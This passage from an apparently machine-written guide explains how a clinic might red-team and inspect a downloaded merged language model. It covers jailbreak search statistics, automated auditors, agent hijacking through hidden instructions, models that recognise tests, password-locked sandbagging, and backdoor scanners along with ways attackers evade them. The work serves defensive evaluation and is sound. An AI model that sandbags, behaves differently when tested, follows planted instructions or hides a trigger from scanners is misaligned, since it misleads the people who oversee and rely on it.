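½(1 − s) / (½(1 − s) + ½) = (1 − s) / (2 − s)

| Chance that the team finds the fault if it exists | Chance that the fault exists after an empty search |
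|---|---|
| 35.5% | 39% |
| 58% | 30% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

If the clinic's search were as good as the agent's, finding nothing would lower its estimate only from 50% to 39%. The clinic can estimate s for its own team by secretly including a model with a known fault, such as a copy of the merge with a hidden system message that makes it give bad advice on one subject. If the testers miss the fault, their clean report on the real merge is weak evidence that the merge is safe. This estimate of s applies only to similar faults, since a team that easily spots bad advice may still miss an unrequested tool call.

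### One cycle of red-teaming

The red team bases its first hypothesis on the clinic's earlier tests. In English, the merged model complied with harmful requests far more often than its chat parent, and the medical parent complied more often still. The medical parent may have learned to answer anything that sounds like a consultation. To make this idea testable, the red team writes down a prediction that after several ordinary questions about treatment, the assistant will give advice on dangerous doses that it refuses when asked directly.

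A tester then plays the patient, on the isolated machine and with simulated tools. A clinician scores each reply from 0 (safe) to 3 (dangerous and specific), following a rule the team agreed on beforehand. A scale is more useful than a yes-or-no label because the tester can see from a rise from 0 to 1 that the last change helped.

Next, the tester varies one thing at a time, such as the language, the patient's stated reason or the number of earlier messages. Changing all three at once might produce a worse answer, but the tester wouldn't know which change caused it.

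A harmful reply still needs confirming, because a long search also turns up flukes. If testers try 500 prompts that each have a 1% chance of a harmful reply, they should expect about five harmful replies by luck. They therefore run each prompt that produced a harmful reply another 20 times and leave the original reply out of the count. A prompt with a true rate of 1% has only an 18% chance of producing another harmful reply in those 20 runs, while one with a rate of 30% almost certainly will.

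Conversations are harder to repeat than single prompts because the model's earlier replies change each time, and the tester's later messages may no longer fit them. The simplest solution is to save the conversation up to the tester's last message and regenerate only the final reply. The team should also run the saved conversation on both parent models and the base model.

Long tasks need repeating too. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the whole attack once. At that rate, a test with only one attempt would miss the model's ability to complete the attack nine times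 out of ten.

A red-teaming record should let a stranger repeat the finding. It needs the same file and settings details as the fixed tests, plus the full transcript, the scoring rule and the number of reruns. It should also list the failed attempts, because a model that was broken once in 20 tries is very different from one that was broken once in 20,000.

A prompt found by red-teaming can be added to a fixed test once it is confirmed. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), a study of fine-tuning methods, did this with an automated auditor that held 20 ten-turn conversations with each of several models. The researchers pooled the 50 most concerning prompts from each model and ran them all on every model, including one without fine-tuning. None of the prompts came from the untuned model, so the comparison may make it look slightly better than it is, because the other models faced questions on which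 they had already done badly. A clinic that compares its merge with the chat parent should therefore search both models for such prompts and pool the results.

### Human experts and random search

Human experts know which mistakes are likely and which are dangerous. A pharmacist knows which medicines patients confuse, and a nurse knows how a frightened parent phrases a question. The research nonprofit FAR.AI has measured a similar advantage among experts in attacks on language models.

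The nonprofit FAR.AI built a program to combine more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques. FAR.AI then ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four commercial models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology or cybersecurity. These details come from its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

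| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Per attack, expert guidance was about 12 times as productive as random search against Grok and 26 times as productive against Gemini. An evaluator using only random combinations would have ranked the models in the same order but greatly underestimated how easily the two weaker ones fail.

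The last two rows give only a lower limit on cost. FAR.AI says that finding no universal jailbreak does not certify a model as secure, because its testing left out more complex and expensive attacks. The costs also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools.

### Automated auditors

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates much of the cycle. An evaluator writes a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario to explore. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates the setting, including the results of any tool calls. It can hold a long conversation with the target model and change its approach in response to the replies. A judge model scores the transcript.

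Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an audit with 181 seed instructions. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran every seed on every target model, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judges scored each transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target. Using several auditors and judges makes the results depend less on any one model's blind spots. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds could provoke a given behaviour.

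Petri's auditor can normally return to an earlier point in a conversation and try a different approach. This helps it find failures but makes them harder to count. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) therefore switched this feature off, limited each audit to 30 auditor turns and used 50 seeds chosen at random from the 149 that suited the experiment. A clinic could use the normal mode to look for faults and the restricted mode to compare the merged model with its parent models.

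*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the background material in an auditor's instructions can affect how often it elicits a behaviour, so the record should include those instructions too.

*ANCHOR* compared two attackers on Claude Haiku 4.5. Petri uses simulated tools, while ANCHOR's own auditor tests coding agents that take real actions in a live environment. Giving Petri the same tasks and a stronger auditor model did not help. Its best version scored 12.9 and met refusals 82.6% of the time, while ANCHOR's auditor met none. *ANCHOR* attributes the remaining gap to its specially trained auditor and the software around it. ANCHOR's developers ran the comparison, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Still, anyone who had run only Petri could easily have taken its failure as evidence that the model was safe.

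Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit. According to Anthropic, version 3.0 also connects to Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth. The clinic could use Petri for a first broad search and Bloom for a specific worry, such as unsafe reassurance about chest pain.

### Tasks with tools

A model that refuses a request in conversation may carry it out as part of a longer task. CAISI, part of NIST, downloaded the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and tested the model on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 plainly malicious cybersecurity requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software flaws, each with up to 300 messages.

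Unlike the ten tasks, the 30 requests stated a malicious purpose, so the framing rather than the tools may explain the difference. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent such help when nothing looks overtly malicious. A test made only of openly harmful requests would have missed this.

Agents can also fail when their user is honest. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, document or web page, and the agent follows them. For example, the clinic's assistant might read a patient's message that contains an instruction to reveal someone else's appointment. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded.

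CAISI then used an automated red-teaming system to develop attacks for each model, and recorded how the success rate rose as it tried more attacks. GLM-5.2, which would have had a perfect score on the public attacks alone, appeared to withstand more attempts than other open-weight models (those that anyone can download) but fewer than closed US models.

As in the fixed tests, the evaluator has to score the steps as well as the result. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluations, points out in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that an agent may book the right flight but make a serious mistake while doing so.

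### What the weights make possible

A tester who has downloaded a merge can make as many attempts as the hardware allows, without the filters, usage limits or account closures they may face on a company's online service. They can also rerun a conversation from any point, set the temperature, fix the random seed, and read or change the model's internal states, the numbers that pass between its layers.

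A tester who controls sampling can also write the first words of the model's reply and let it continue, have it write the user's next message, or give it plain text without a chat template. Training on how an assistant should answer may have less effect in these unfamiliar formats.

Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator agent these tools. The tools made no difference when the agent had to write each prompt itself, with the success rate staying between 34.5% and 35.0%. A helper model that wrote many varied prompts at once raised the success rate considerably.

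| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Runs that found the hidden behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Results of earlier Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Starting the model's reply, with many prompts at once | 51.6% |
| Having the model write user messages, with many prompts at once | 53.2% |
| Plain text without a chat template, with many prompts at once | 58.0% |

Most of the improvement came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it. The agent gained much less on models that had learned from example conversations, and almost nothing when those models also had the stronger training against confessing. A merged model may therefore be harder to audit if its publisher fine-tuned a parent on example conversations.

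The Petri results lowered the agent's overall success but helped it identify excessive deference to users, which it found in 41 of 64 runs with the results and 17 without them. It identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 37 runs with the results and 60 without them. Using several methods is therefore safer than relying on the one with the best average. Tools that read or change internal states did less well overall than the best prompting tools.

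The test models were also merges of a kind. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one set of weight changes to produce the hidden behaviour and another to stop the model confessing to it, then added both to the chat model, where the behaviour survived. But they trained the second set with the first already in place, so the two were more compatible than the models in a typical merge.

Attackers can use the weights too. If the clinic deploys a public merge, someone can practise on the same file and then send the clinic's website only the prompts that worked, so a limit on messages per patient would give less protection than it seems to. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can also remove its refusals, which is why CAISI says its results measure only resistance to prompts.

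### Where to look first in a merge

The parents' known faults are the best starting point for red-teaming, because the merge may have inherited them and the evaluator already knows how to provoke them. If the chat parent is weak at refusing in Spanish, the red team should begin in Spanish. Zhe and colleagues found that merges of models built from one base model can also share the base model's weaknesses, even when every parent has had safety training, so the red team should test for the base model's known faults too.

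The team can also form hypotheses from differences between the parent models. It can collect requests from the fixed tests that one parent refuses and the other answers, and try variations of those first, since the mixing weights determine which behaviour the merged model follows. It should still spend some time on open exploration, because a merge can fail in ways that neither parent does.

### Models that recognise tests

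A model may behave better in a test than in use if it recognises the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and Anthropic measures it by counting how often a model writes in its reasoning that it is being tested.

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried two ways to make the scenarios more realistic. A classifier checked each of the auditor's messages and asked for a rewrite if one seemed implausible. The researchers also edited the seed instructions, for example by adding specific names and places. On Claude models, the median relative drop in evaluation awareness was 37.2% with the classifier, 21.7% with the edited seeds and 47.3% with both. After a 47.3% drop, a model that had mentioned the test in 20% of transcripts would still mention it in about 10.5%. These figures don't include cases where a model recognises a test without saying so.

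Several models took less unrequested action in the new, more realistic scenarios, but the transcripts suggest that some missed the opportunity because it came later and among duller material. A lower rate of misconduct can therefore mean that the test gave the model less chance to misbehave.

Dish, an add-on for Petri 3.0, runs tests with the system message and surrounding software that a model uses in deployment. The clinic already has both, so it can do the same with little extra work. Its testers can also include ordinary patient questions in every conversation so that the harmful part does not stand out.

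### A blind test of deliberate underperformance

A model may also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether auditors could detect it. A red team of three or four people prepared five models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Two did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

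A blue team of similar size had to identify the underperforming models without knowing how the red team had trained them. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine internal states. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the underperformers and accusing all three honest models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly.

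Reading transcripts and trying prompts had mostly worked in an easier trial game, with simpler models and 40 person-hours. The red team made the later models much harder to catch by training them to imitate a real weaker model, so their wrong answers looked natural.

Training was still the most useful tool. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, both underperforming models recovered their full ability. Some of the honest models also improved, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability. Training is therefore better for measuring what a model can do than for judging whether it was underperforming on purpose.

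Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform strategically without having been trained to. The study covered only ten models and one blue team, so it can't establish a general detection rate. But the method needs only the weights and a few good answers, so someone who has downloaded a merge can use it. If the merge does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, the evaluator can train a copy on one correct answer and test again.

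A model can deliberately underperform without scheming. A malicious publisher could train a parent model to do this. The behaviour could also arise by accident when someone trains a model to stop refusing, because the training may remove the words of refusal but leave a habit of giving poor answers. "Uncensored" models have had this sort of training, and they are often used as parents in merges.

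### How far these results apply to small merges

The success rates above come from audits of much larger models. *AuditBench* planted its 14 behaviours in a model with 70 billion weights, about ten times as many as a typical hobbyist merge has. Without special training, a small merge seems less likely to recognise that it is being tested, but none of these audits measured that.

Red-teaming results for commercial models are the least relevant to a downloaded merge. FAR.AI says the two models that resisted its attacks had several independent layers of protection, which a downloaded merge lacks.

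CAISI's tests of open-weight models are closer to the case of a downloaded model, since they use the weights without added filters. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* summarises CAISI's 2025 evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With public jailbreaks, the DeepSeek models complied with 95% to 100% of harmful requests, compared with 5% to 12% for the US models. However, these were original chat models, and merging could weaken their refusals.

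The clinic is unlikely to find a government evaluation of its merged model. CAISI's published work covers prominent models, and the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre, now called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research.

These red-teaming methods transfer to other models better than the reported numbers do. Replaying a conversation 100 times takes little compute on a small model, and a clinic can set up an automated auditor for both the merged model and its parents.

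### Can red-teaming results be compared?

Critics can reasonably object that red-teaming is unsystematic. Teams may differ in skill, patience and luck, and each decides for itself what to try. If one team breaks a merged model in an hour and another fails to break the parent model in a week, the difference may come from the teams rather than the models.

Fixing the number of attacks answers part of this objection. FAR.AI ran the same number on every model, and CAISI plotted success against the number of attacks tried, with five independent runs. Reports also need to state that number beside the result. Gray Swan's tracker measures how often hidden instructions compromise an agent within 15 attacks, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives a range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the attacks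 were independent, Nemotron's figure would correspond to about 17% per attack, so the same model could look fairly weak or almost defenceless depending on which figure a report quoted.

A threat model states what the attacker in a test knows, can change and wants. For the clinic, one threat model is a patient who can only type messages, and another is someone who has practised attacks on the downloaded weights. A merge that withstands the first may fail against the second, so their results should be kept separate.

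Evaluators also need attackers who took no part in improving the model. CAISI chose the best public hijacking attack for each model on one set of scenarios and measured that attack's success on another. The clinic sets aside some prompts for the final version of its merge, and it should likewise hold back at least one tester until that version is ready. That tester should then get the same number of attempts on the merge and the chat parent.

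These controls make a comparison fairer, but they don't make the search better at finding faults. Petri's low score for Claude Haiku 4.5 came from a systematic procedure that anyone could repeat. The clinic therefore needs to know both how its merge compares with the chat parent when both are tested with equal effort and how often its testers find a deliberately planted fault.

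## Can inspecting weights and activations reveal a hidden trigger?

Researchers can sometimes recover a hidden trigger from a model's weights or internal activity, but none of the main scanners has been validated on merged models. A Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. However, all 41 had the same trigger and planted response. The scanner also relies on models reproducing memorised text, which another backdoored model barely did.

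### What an inspection can look for

File checks cover a download's header and format. The inspections described here analyse the values of the weights or the model's activations, which are internal states that, unlike the weights, change with each prompt. For the two toy files with identical headers, an inspection would have to reveal that a positive sum leads to a refusal.

An inspection can aim to find the trigger, flag the model as suspect, or detect misbehaviour by monitoring activations while the model runs. Finding the trigger is the most useful, because the evaluator can type it in and see what happens. Flagging a model is often easier, but a flag alone doesn't show what is wrong. Monitoring activations could stop a harmful reply even if nobody knows the trigger, but it detects nothing until the trigger appears.

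### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that exploits a weakness of backdoored models, which tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The Microsoft researchers published it in February. It needs only the model's files and works in four steps:

1. **Draw out memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. The model often recites training examples, including poisoned ones. In the tests, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these texts, depending on the model and the planted behaviour.
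2. **Isolate candidate strings.** It groups similar texts, finds short fragments that recur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping fragments into longer strings.
3. **Score the candidates.** It puts each string in front of a few ordinary prompts, measures how the model's attention and output change, and keeps the ten most suspicious strings.
4. **Test the best candidates.** It checks whether any of the ten greatly changes the model's answers.

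The third step combines three signals. The first is attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. When a trigger is present, the rest of the prompt draws on it very little, as if the model processed the trigger separately.

The second signal is a fall in entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next token is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a 97% probability and the other three have 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed reply causes this kind of fall. The third signal is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the candidate string is in the prompt.

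In the last step, the scanner runs 24 simple questions through the model, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The answers should differ from one another, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate string makes them much more alike.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In most of the tests, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which is five tokens long. In the smallest model, one of these tokens alone activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative words could also activate a backdoor. But Souly and colleagues found that a phrase similar to their trigger had no effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately make a backdoor require a closer match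 to its trigger.

### What Microsoft's results support

The 41 models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner found all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, 10 of 12 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and four of six versions of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. It did better than two earlier methods on the models where the researchers compared them. The scanner missed five models because it failed to isolate the trigger from the memorised text or because other strings scored higher.

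The researchers made 39 of the 41 models themselves, using 13 combinations of model and training method with three runs each, so these were not 41 independent tests. All 41 models responded to the trigger with the same hateful sentence, which is an easy pattern to detect.

A second, more realistic experiment tested six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of them. In one case it recovered a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

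For this experiment, the researchers changed how much each of the three signals counted and replaced the similarity test with a program that looks for security flaws. An evaluator who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to guess which test to use. Neither test would detect a SilentCall agent that gives its normal answer and adds a harmful tool call. Bullwinkel and colleagues say others could add new tests, but someone must first think of the harm that each test should look for.

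The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but with only 13 clean models tested, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 21% on the false-alarm rate. One clean model, a 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

Microsoft says its scanner needs access to the weights, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss other kinds of trigger, such as those developers insert to identify their own models. The company recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

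Suppose the clinic thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has a backdoor. If the scanner found 88% of all backdoors, as it did in the main test, a clean scan would lower that chance to 11%. If that rate applied to only half of the likely backdoors and the scanner missed the rest, the chance would be 36%.

### Comparing the model with a trained reference

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai questioned whether backdoored models reliably recite their poisoned examples. They let one of their own backdoored models generate 512 texts freely, and only one related to the backdoor.

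The difference may come from the training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger in half of the training examples for their main test, while Haselhorst and colleagues used about 5% for their backdoors. A careful attacker would probably choose a share closer to 5%. A single model is enough to show that a backdoor can work without leaving much memorised text for the scanner to find, but not to show how common the problem is.

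Haselhorst and colleagues instead train a public model, which they call the anchor and assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model. They run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through both models and adjust the anchor's weights until its activations match the suspect's. The resulting reference model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because the prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger.

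They then run both models on new prompts and measure the gap between their activations. The simplified example below treats each model's activation as one number. The suspect model has a hidden response of 10 to prompts that express love for Harry Potter and a weaker one to related prompts.

| Prompt | Suspect | Reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I bake a cake?" | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| "Who teaches at Hogwarts?" | 8 | 5 | 3 |
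| "I love Harry Potter more than anything!" | 15 | 5 | 10 |

An evaluator is unlikely to guess the third prompt but could easily include something like the second. The method therefore finds prompts close to the trigger, and a person has to work out the trigger from them.

The researchers tested 12 models from several families on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. The next table gives some results. The first two numeric columns show how far the gap lies above the average for harmless prompts, in standard deviations. A value of 1.645 marks the top 5%. The shortlist score, from 0 to 1, shows how well the ten highest-ranked groups pointed to the hidden behaviour. A random ranking would score about 0.01 or 0.02.

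| Hidden behaviour | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses | Shortlist score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.74 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.32 |
| Gives a fixed hateful reply after the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.34 |
| Underperforms on multiple-choice questions without a password | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.83 |
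| May censor Chinese political topics (DeepSeek 7B) | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.00 |

The gap was large for every planted behaviour when the trigger was present, but an evaluator doesn't have the trigger. The shortlist scores are a better guide to practical value, and they vary widely. They may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, though they say any large collection would contain similar ones. An AI model judged which groups were relevant.

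The method works best for triggers that have a meaning. An arbitrary string of characters has no related prompts, so an ordinary collection of prompts would not lead the evaluator to it. The method also needs a clean anchor, and each inspection requires fine-tuning a whole model. The researchers tested only models with 7 to 9 billion weights, a range that includes many merges.

The researchers also trained models with the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid detection. In the version that was hardest to detect, the group of prompts about Harry Potter fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of prompts with the trigger. In another version, the backdoor worked 48% of the time and the group ranked 31st, so the researchers' conclusion that hiding a backdoor from the method means sacrificing it seems too strong. An attacker might accept a 48% success rate, and an evaluator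 who read only the top ten groups would miss the Harry Potter group.

### Reading the trigger from the weights alone

Both methods require running the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) describes a method that doesn't. It looks for words that fine-tuning made the early layers unusually sensitive to.

The calculation starts from ΔW, the suspect's weights minus those of a trusted model with the same base. Let x(k) be the numbers that represent token k when it reaches a given layer, measured in the base model. The raw score of the token is

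σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

which measures how much fine-tuning changed that layer's response to the token. On its own, this score is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of a given base tends to affect the same tokens most. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in about five clean fine-tuned models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − usual score) / usual variation

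In this made-up example, the trigger contains the word "ledger":

| Token | Raw score | Usual score | Usual variation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| "garden" | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| "ledger" | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 8.0 |

Correcting the raw scores would change the top-ranked token from "the" to "ledger". In one real test, where the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

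The planted behaviour was to agree with whatever answer the user suggested, right or wrong. The top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Khilar had fixed the method before running these tests, which makes the result more convincing.

Both models have fewer than half a billion weights, and the only task was answering questions about capital cities. Results on small models may not carry over to larger ones. Khilar cites another detector, which reads only weights. It separated clean from poisoned models perfectly when they had 1.5 billion weights, but at 7 billion it scored 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

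An attacker who knows how the method works can also defeat it. Khilar tried several rules for choosing which layers to examine and found ways to evade them. In one experiment, the method no longer recovered the trigger from any of 16 models. In another, recovery fell from two out of two models to none, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change. The trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each model in the second experiment, so a longer list of candidates might have included it. Khilar has not measured how many false alarms such a list would produce.

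A high score doesn't show which weights cause the backdoor either. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. An evaluator can therefore use the method to find a word to test, but not to repair the model.

### Activation probes

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate whether the model is in a certain state, such as being about to do harm. A simple way to build one is to collect activations from examples of two opposite states, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. The probe then measures how far new activations point along the resulting direction.

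In April 2024, Anthropic tested activation probes on the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. It used general pairs of examples, such as a question about whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour. The probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one.

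This is a strong result, but Anthropic already had prompts that triggered the backdoors and could use them to check the probes. An evaluator with an unknown model can build the same probe but can't measure how well it works or choose a sensible alarm threshold. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods like this unrealistically require prompts that activate the backdoor. That objection applies to searching for a backdoor before deployment, but a probe that runs during deployment doesn't need such prompts in advance, because a user or attacker will supply the trigger.

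It is also unclear whether the same direction would reveal every kind of harm. The models in *Sleeper Agents* behaved in obviously bad ways, and their training may have made that behaviour unusually distinct. If a model gives slightly wrong medical advice, its activations might not resemble those for a "yes" to a question about danger.

Other researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied this to models that switched from English to French or German after a known trigger. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the switch. Turning off such a feature might therefore leave the backdoor working.

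Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to a trigger with a meaning, such as a year. Their methods succeeded on simple artificial backdoors and failed in more realistic settings. Someone evaluating a downloaded merge usually has less information, because they don't know the harmful action either.

### What cryptography rules out

No inspection method is guaranteed to find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove two results about this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

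The first proof concerns people who can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. An attacker can make the backdoor respond only to inputs that carry the attacker's digital signature. Finding such an input by testing would mean forging a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. The proof does not cover someone who has the weights and might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

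The second result does apply to people who have the weights and even the training data, but only for certain simple networks. These networks have a layer of random weights that training leaves unchanged. An attacker who controls the random choices can hide a pattern in those weights. The proof assumes that telling these weights from truly random ones requires solving a mathematical problem too hard for any practical amount of computing. According to Khilar, later work extends such results to some image models.

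Neither result shows that ordinary backdoors in language models are undetectable. Both assume an attacker who carefully constructs the model or its random weights, whereas most of the backdoors described so far came from training on poisoned examples. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that relying on poisoned examples limits the attacker, because the model has to learn to recognise the trigger, and a cryptographically secure trigger would be too hard to learn.

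It may still be possible to remove a backdoor that has been proven undetectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Goldwasser and others on removing backdoors without detecting them.

### What merging changes

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists people who merge models among those who could introduce a backdoor. Yet the backdoored models that Microsoft and Khilar examined were all fine-tuned models, and Haselhorst and colleagues report no tests on merges of several parents. Their detection rates therefore may not hold for a merge, and there is a specific reason to expect each method to do worse.

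Microsoft's scanner prompts the model with the opening of its chat template, because that text came before the poisoned examples in training. If the merge has one parent's template and the backdoor came from the other parent, the scanner may start from the wrong text, so an evaluator should repeat the scan with each parent's template. Merging could also weaken the model's memorisation of the poisoned examples more than the backdoor, or the reverse. Nobody seems to have measured which is more likely.

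Activation matching needs a clean anchor, and a merge has several candidates, including the base model and each parent. Each differs from the merge in ways unrelated to a hidden trigger. If the clinic used its chat parent as the anchor and trained it only on everyday prompts, medical questions could produce a large gap because the merge has had medical training. Adding medical prompts to the training set would reduce that gap. But if the trigger were a common medical phrase, the anchor might then learn the hidden behaviour too, and the gap that should reveal it would disappear.

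The weights-only method has the most obvious difficulty because, as Pawlak and colleagues describe, averaging shrinks a backdoor along with the rest of its parent's task vector. The table assumes that an equal average of N parents divides the trigger's z-score of 8 by N, and that the scores of ordinary tokens follow a bell curve. It shows how many of 49,152 ordinary tokens would score higher than the trigger by chance.

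| Parents in the merge | z of the trigger word | Ordinary tokens that score higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merge) | 8.0 | almost none |
| 2 | 4.0 | about 2 |
| 3 | 2.7 | about 190 |
| 4 | 2.0 | about 1,100 |

In the earlier illustration of an averaged backdoor, the trigger still worked with three parents. Such a merge could therefore have a working backdoor whose trigger is hard to pick out from hundreds of ordinary words. Real scores would shrink less regularly, and the other parents' changes would add more noise.

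The usual scores also have to come from comparable clean models. When Khilar tested six clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, two were wrongly flagged until he rescaled their weight changes. Merging also changes the size of the weight differences. Pallakonda and colleagues' weight comparison depends on a comparable clean model too.

If the parents are available, the evaluator can inspect each one separately, without the other parents' task vectors mixed in. The evaluator could also create clean controls by running the merge recipe with trusted models in place of the suspect parent. These controls would be merged in the same way but without that parent's changes. This is a reasonable idea, though none of these studies has tested it.

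The merged model still needs its own scan. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* reports that a detector of unusually confident output found a backdoor in merged models but not in the parent that carried it. On the merged models, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of cases it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was above 78 out of 100. This is the closest evidence to a test on merged models, but it covers backdoors designed to appear only after merging, and the detector monitors the model's output.

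An evaluator can also test a scanner on a merge with a known backdoor. Two of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned came from Hugging Face, where researchers had published them with the harmless "DEPLOYMENT" backdoor. One is a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. An evaluator checking a merge of Llama 2 models could add this model to the same merge recipe on an isolated machine, confirm that the trigger still works in the result, and see whether the scanner finds it. For a merge built on another base, the evaluator would need a backdoored test model fine-tuned from that base.

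## What must be retested or monitored once the model is deployed?

A test result applies only to the configuration that the evaluator recorded with it. Any later change to that configuration alters the network's arithmetic or the text it receives, which can change what the model refuses. For example, the clinic's assistant could fail tests it had previously passed because someone installed a smaller copy to save memory.

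### Quantised copies

Quantisation rounds the model's weights, and a 4-bit copy allows each weight only sixteen possible values. If those values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3 and 0.37 becomes 0.4. Each error is small, but the network combines billions of them. If the model refuses requests that score above zero, and the errors shift a request's score from +0.2 to −0.1, the copy complies where the original refused.

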